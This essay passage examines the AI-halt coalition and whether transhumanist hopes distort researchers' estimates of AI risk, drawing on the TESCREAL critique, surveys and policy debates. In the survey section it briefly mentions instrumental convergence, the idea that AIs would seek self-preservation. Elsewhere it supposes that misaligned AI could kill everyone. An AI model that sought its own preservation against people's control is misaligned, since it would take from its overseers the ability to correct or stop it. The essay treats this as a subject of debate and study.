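The Dossier's complaint is about founders and money, and it doesn't mention cryonics or uploading. It concedes that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's suspicion of transhumanism may be genuine, but accuses the coalition's architects of having "harvested" it. A hostile writer could go one step further and tell *War Room* listeners that some of those architects' colleagues are transhumanists. Sanders has since attacked transhumanism by name in his October column for *The Atlantic*, so the same story could now hurt the researchers with the left as well.

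### How the groups present themselves

MIRI (2024) says it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believes nothing less will prevent disaster. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, written by an employee, describes the institute's rule that staff speak bluntly. MIRI has followed this rule when discussing the danger of AI. It has also been open about its transhumanist hopes, but in footnotes and online supplements that few allies will see.

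The Future of Life Institute talks about protecting ordinary life. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, has a budget of up to $8 million and began in five states, according to the institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). Tegmark told AFP that AI offers incredible opportunities for humanity to flourish, and the declaration promises "unprecedented health and prosperity" from controllable tools. Most transhumanists would welcome better health, but the institute also condemns those who would alter humanity, which puts it on one side of a dispute that MIRI mostly confines to footnotes.

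PauseAI's name suggests a temporary halt, but its members may not all want that, as Lichdar's case shows. Byrnes placed the group under a vision in which nobody builds such AI "either for now or ever". This ambiguity is useful to a campaign that needs volunteers, and nobody has to resolve it until a halt exists.

When Miller posted his talk on LessWrong, Kaj Sotala, a long-standing contributor, replied that he had expected to applaud an attempt to reach conservatives in their own language. But he thought Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community by counting rationalists, as LessWrong's regulars often call themselves, among the people trying to destroy religion. He expected sympathetic listeners to stop trusting the people who had done the most work on AI safety.

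Miller answered that moral stigma is the main power campaigners have and that technical safety work often just makes AI companies look responsible. He thought rationalists were naive and that bad actors in the industry were manipulating them. Miller and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had also argued there about press coverage of the conference.

Miller was open about what he rejects, and it lost him allies among the researchers. Connor Leahy, who signed the declaration for the campaign group ControlAI, defends such openness in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, an essay he co-wrote. He accepts that honest people make more opponents and lose influence, but thinks they should be honest anyway, because a lie does unpredictable damage to potential allies as well as enemies. He was criticizing people who concealed their views about racing to build AI, but the argument applies equally to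 people who conceal transhumanist hopes. A pastor would take the news of MIRI's footnote better from his partners than from a hostile newsletter, which would leave him wondering what else they had left out.

A campaigner with two minutes on the radio can reasonably leave out her hopes for the year 3000, just as an archbishop who opposes superintelligence can leave out his belief in the resurrection of the dead. She has a stronger duty to explain those hopes when an ally asks directly, or when they change what she is proposing. The hope for human enhancement does change the proposal, because Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to do the work that would end the halt.

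### Agreeing only on the next step

Ben Cumming, who runs communications for the Future of Life Institute, told the Inquirer that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are fighting for the same thing. The usual defence of such a coalition is that its members only need to agree on what to do next. Governments, for example, signed the treaty against biological weapons for many different reasons. A Catholic and a cryonicist can both want to stop a company from launching a superintelligence next year without either converting the other. If the launch would kill everyone, refusing to cooperate would not get either of them the future they want.

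This defence works only if the allies agree on the next step. Sanders wants a pause by law and a treaty with China, Bannon wants an order from Trump and a quarantine of China, and MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown. They share support for government review of powerful models before release, which the Humans First letter requested and the Sanders and Casar bill would set up. Most signatories would call that a good start. MIRI believes that only a shutdown will work, so for MIRI, review is useful mainly if it leads to stronger measures.

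The partners also have to trust one another to keep the bargain. Researchers might reasonably worry that conservatives who distrust international bodies would abandon a treaty if a president they liked told them to. Conservatives might worry that the researchers would announce that they had solved alignment and ask to build the superintelligence they wanted.

The second worry concerns events that may be decades away. Enhancement would become a problem sooner, because the children who are supposed to solve alignment would have to be born soon after a halt began, if not before. Within the first few years of the halt, a legislature could easily take up a bill against selecting embryos for intelligence, and people who had campaigned together for the halt would then have reason to lobby against each other.

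## Whether the hopes distort judgement of the risk

People who dislike transhumanism can still take transhumanists' warnings about AI seriously, as many in the coalition for a halt do. Several critics think they are wrong to do so, because transhumanist hopes have damaged the judgement of the people who hold them. Some say that anyone who expects to escape death will accept far too much danger to do it. Others say that AI safety is a religion in secular form, or that it inherited its priorities from the eugenics movement. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, complain instead that safety advocates have become too fearful to pursue a future they once wanted.

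### Whether hope lowers estimates of the danger

Hope could lead someone to underestimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or, without changing their estimate, make them too willing to take the risk.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of accepting too much risk, not of underestimating it. He points out that Bostrom still thinks a premature superintelligence could easily cause human extinction, but favours an early launch because the benefits would be so large. Accepting that risk need not be a mistake for a person deciding only about their own life, since someone who badly wants another thousand years has more to gain. But a launch would also risk the lives of people who don't share that wish. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most people, yet he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

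Yudkowsky's case is evidence against the idea that hope lowers people's estimates of the danger. He has wanted a superintelligence since 1996, yet he thinks that building one with present methods would kill everyone. His estimate of the danger rose from almost nothing to near certainty while his hope survived, so the hope cannot have determined the estimate. It may have delayed the change, since he has said that technophilia made him slow to see the danger.

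Émile Torres, one of transhumanism's harshest critics, says that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine much the same future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everybody. Torres says this in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. If Torres is right, the hope the two groups share can't explain why their estimates of the risk differ.

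The heads of AI companies seem to fit the critics' expectations better. Amodei hopes for a doubled human lifespan and has published a long account of how AI could go terribly wrong, yet he continues to build it. He states the dangers openly, so his hopes probably affect how much danger he will accept more than how much he sees. But money, or fear of a less careful rival, would lead to the same behaviour. Häggström warns that intelligence doesn't protect anyone from motivated reasoning, though the motives he suspects in Amodei are glory and ambition.

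The examples of Yudkowsky and Amodei can't settle whether these hopes distort judgement of the risk, because people chose their jobs partly according to how dangerous they thought AI was. An enthusiast who became convinced that AI would kill everyone would be unlikely to found an AI company.

Comparing people's overall estimates of doom can also mislead, because an overall estimate multiplies the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence by the chance of disaster if they do. If an enthusiast puts these at 90% and 20%, and a sceptic puts them at 10% and 50%, the enthusiast's overall estimate is 18% and the sceptic's is 5%, although the enthusiast thinks a superintelligence would be much less likely to cause disaster. Believing that AI will be powerful raises both hope and fear, and this could hide the effect of wishful thinking.

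### What a survey would have to ask

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes close to testing for wishful thinking. Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning when humanity should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists, with four possible answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted the science AI soon gave this claim an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

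Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary caution, if people decide how dangerous the technology is and then how soon they want it. Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases from Bill Joy's essay on giving up dangerous technologies, but none of the passages changed opinions much. Field attributes the disagreement to many experts not knowing the arguments, and those least familiar with them were the least worried. The link is weak, though. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

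Neither Field's survey nor McKenzie's analysis of the LessWrong answers relates transhumanist hopes to estimates of AI risk. Field reports no question about cryonics or life extension. McKenzie compares confidence in cryonics with signing up for it, not with fear of AI or support for a pause. Field's sample is also limited, since only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and about 9% of those were safety researchers.

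To test whether these hopes distort judgement of the risk, a survey would have to ask the same people how much they want a very long life, how likely they think a disaster is if someone builds a superintelligence soon, and whether they would support a pause. Even then, a correlation would not show which came first. A medical breakthrough might provide a better test. Suppose researchers found a treatment for ageing without using AI. People who had been counting on superintelligence to save them could reasonably become more patient, but they would have no new evidence about how dangerous AI is. If they also began to rate AI as more dangerous, their earlier estimates were probably wishful.

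### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving machines will transform the world), cosmism (the ambition to settle and re-engineer the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists, who for many years included Torres, think that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

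Gebru and Torres began using the label "TESCREAL" as shorthand when writing about the people who shaped the field. They had to keep repeating people's affiliations, for instance that Bostrom was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and that his institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle of ideologies that the label covers.

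A 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the journal *First Monday*, summarised in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), divides eugenics into two waves. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. In the second, from the 1990s, genetic engineering offered the prospect of improving people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism connects the two waves, because first-wave eugenicists developed it. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist.

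They then argue that the seven movements share members and donors as well as origins, and that the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave persist in them. Their evidence includes statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray's work on race and intelligence, and a preoccupation with IQ. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, even though many people working on the technology don't hold them.

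The historical evidence about where transhumanism came from is strong, and Benson-Tilsen's plan for people with IQs above 200 shows that an interest in selecting for intelligence continues. It is less clear how this would distort anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. The most plausible way is that people who prize intelligence overrate what it can do. Jaiswal writes that lack of intelligence isn't the only reason hunger and war persist, since ending them takes cooperation on an enormous scale. If so, transhumanists may be too hopeful about superintelligence, but their fears don't depend on cooperation in the same way, because an attacker doesn't need the victims to agree to anything.

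Another of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. They argue that engineers can test a system for safety when they know what it is for, but nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems with definite purposes, which is close to Aguirre's preference for powerful tools over general, autonomous AI.

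Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label is useful for pointing out shared assumptions that a newcomer could easily miss. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, but both assume that AI will decide much of the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. However, Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

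### Which harms count as safety

Critics also say that people who dream of a vast future neglect those whom AI harms today. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro, argues that AI safety leaves out anti-Blackness because of the field's roots, and relies on Gebru and Torres for that history. To measure the neglect, Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025.

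Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers in that time, overtaking research on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva put each paper in one category, defining ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about a racially biased medical algorithm would therefore count as ethics, however it was described. Silva acknowledges that the definitions are the study's main design decision. Eight in 2,182 is still strikingly low, since a paper about misuse could easily mention race in passing.

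The counts show that safety researchers pay little attention to race, but not why. Silva quotes two people who rank extinction above present harms. Tegmark said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter", and Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Neither is an obvious example of transhumanist influence. Hinton came to the subject through decades of work on neural networks, and Tegmark's institute condemns people who want to alter humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely to happen soon has a reason to put it first, whatever future they hope for.

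Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, support the charge that the field neglects current harms, without relying on claims about its transhumanist origins. They show that researchers and organisations often define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, which sidelines work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, and judge each project on its merits.

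### Heaven and the end of the world

Gebru and Torres also compare the TESCREAL movements to religions, since the same people preach that properly aligned AI would bring paradise and that misaligned AI would bring doom. Torres has elsewhere described the movements as a secular religion that atheists invented to supply the meaning and hope they no longer found in a traditional one. Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* makes a similar case to a general audience, presenting Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space settlement as a promise of escape from death. Thelot argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that the predicted catastrophe "is no different than the ones of yesteryears", so the warnings matter more as a sign of old anxieties than as a guide for lawmakers.

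Thelot's inference is weak. Nobody would be left to record a prediction of human extinction that came true, so the failure of all the recorded ones is unsurprising. People also described nuclear war in the language of the Apocalypse, though the bombs were real. A prediction's likeness to older prophecies is a reason to ask what it is based on, and if it is based on a claim about how machines with goals behave, that claim can be examined.

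The comparison with religious sects would be more damaging if it showed that believers ignore evidence. Sects often survive after a date they set proves wrong, and Yudkowsky once gave 2010 as his target for the Singularity. But by the end of 2002 he had stopped trying to hasten it, because he had decided that his reason for expecting a good result was false. It is unusual for a member of a sect to give up the promise of paradise and keep only the threat, as he did, though his confidence may not have changed much.

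Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. This addresses the label, but Torres also asks, more specifically, what would be off limits in pursuing paradise. Brennan answers that Torres's examples of what the movement does are activities such as raising money, advising governments and talking to journalists. Brennan adds that the people who fear AI expect it long before 2100, so they are not giving up their lives for a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan also says that their philosophers treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve.

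Gebru, by contrast, remembers someone back from an effective altruism conference telling her, more than ten years before the Truthdig conversation, that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many future people were at stake. The two accounts may describe different people, or Gebru's may describe the same community before AI seemed close. Very large hopes lead some careful thinkers to accept very large dangers in theory, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do when they compare a chance of eutopia with the certainty of a merely wonderful future.

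### "A form of murder"

Andreessen thinks the danger comes from caution. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his 2023 claim that slowing AI will cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The paper calls this a longtermist obligation, which seems wrong, since his examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which affect people living now or soon.

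The accusation that delaying AI lets people die becomes one of betrayal when aimed at someone like Yudkowsky, who once promised to hasten the technology he now wants to halt. But it assumes that AI would have saved those people. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, a little under 8% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all those deaths, the delay would on average save more lives than were lost to it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than eight percentage points. This comparison counts lives, not how long each would have lasted. Andreessen could answer that the chance is already close to zero, in which case the disagreement is about that estimate.

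Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has not given up the transhumanist hope either. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares the visions of MIRI, Andreessen and Gebru's research institute DAIR, finds that for MIRI a better future can come only once survival is secure. This changes the order of events more than the goal. The charge of betrayal fits better when transhumanists join campaigns whose other members would never lift a halt on AI development. A seventy-year-old hoping for a cure could reasonably resent that alliance, even if he agreed that AI was dangerous.

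### People who let the hopes go

An argument can be sound even if the person who thought of it badly wanted it to be true. If a mechanic who needs the work says your brake pads are worn, you can look at the pads. But if he says only that the car doesn't feel right, his need for the work matters, because you have nothing else to go on. Much of the case about AI can be checked, like the brake pads, but an estimate of the probability of doom, whether high or low, rests partly on judgement that nobody else can check. Motives unrelated to the hope of living for ever may also distort that judgement. An organisation that raises money by warning of a danger has a reason to overrate it, and a company that sells the technology has a reason to underrate it.

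People who don't share the hopes can also have the same fears. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The same proportion knew at most the name of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, so most of those who agreed probably didn't get their concern from his writing about the future. Torres, who rejects the hopes entirely, has written that if advanced technology keeps developing at its present pace, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

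One former transhumanist explained online why the label no longer fitted them. They had expected nanotechnology to bring abundance, medicine to cure ageing and AI to solve everything else. Calling themselves a transhumanist came to seem pointless unless they acted on it, so they spent several years on AI strategy research, but disliked it and stopped. Therapy helped them more than waiting for AI. They also admitted that they had half-consciously wanted AI to come sooner so that it would fix the causes of their anxiety. They now think a bad outcome is more likely than a good one.

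This is direct testimony that hope can make a person want faster AI progress, and the writer became more pessimistic about AI as the hope faded. But one reader suspected that the new outlook was the rationalisation, and that people who give up working on AI safety tend to adopt whatever beliefs make them feel better.

Lichdar, the PauseAI member who came to despise AI, replied to this account with a similar story. Lichdar had worked in technology companies since at least 2012 and largely shared their outlook until 2023. Lichdar still doesn't mind research on life extension, but wants to die eventually so that children can take over, and finds something beautiful in that. Losing the hope may have let Lichdar see the danger, as the critics would expect, but it is at least as likely that Lichdar gave up the hope because of the danger.
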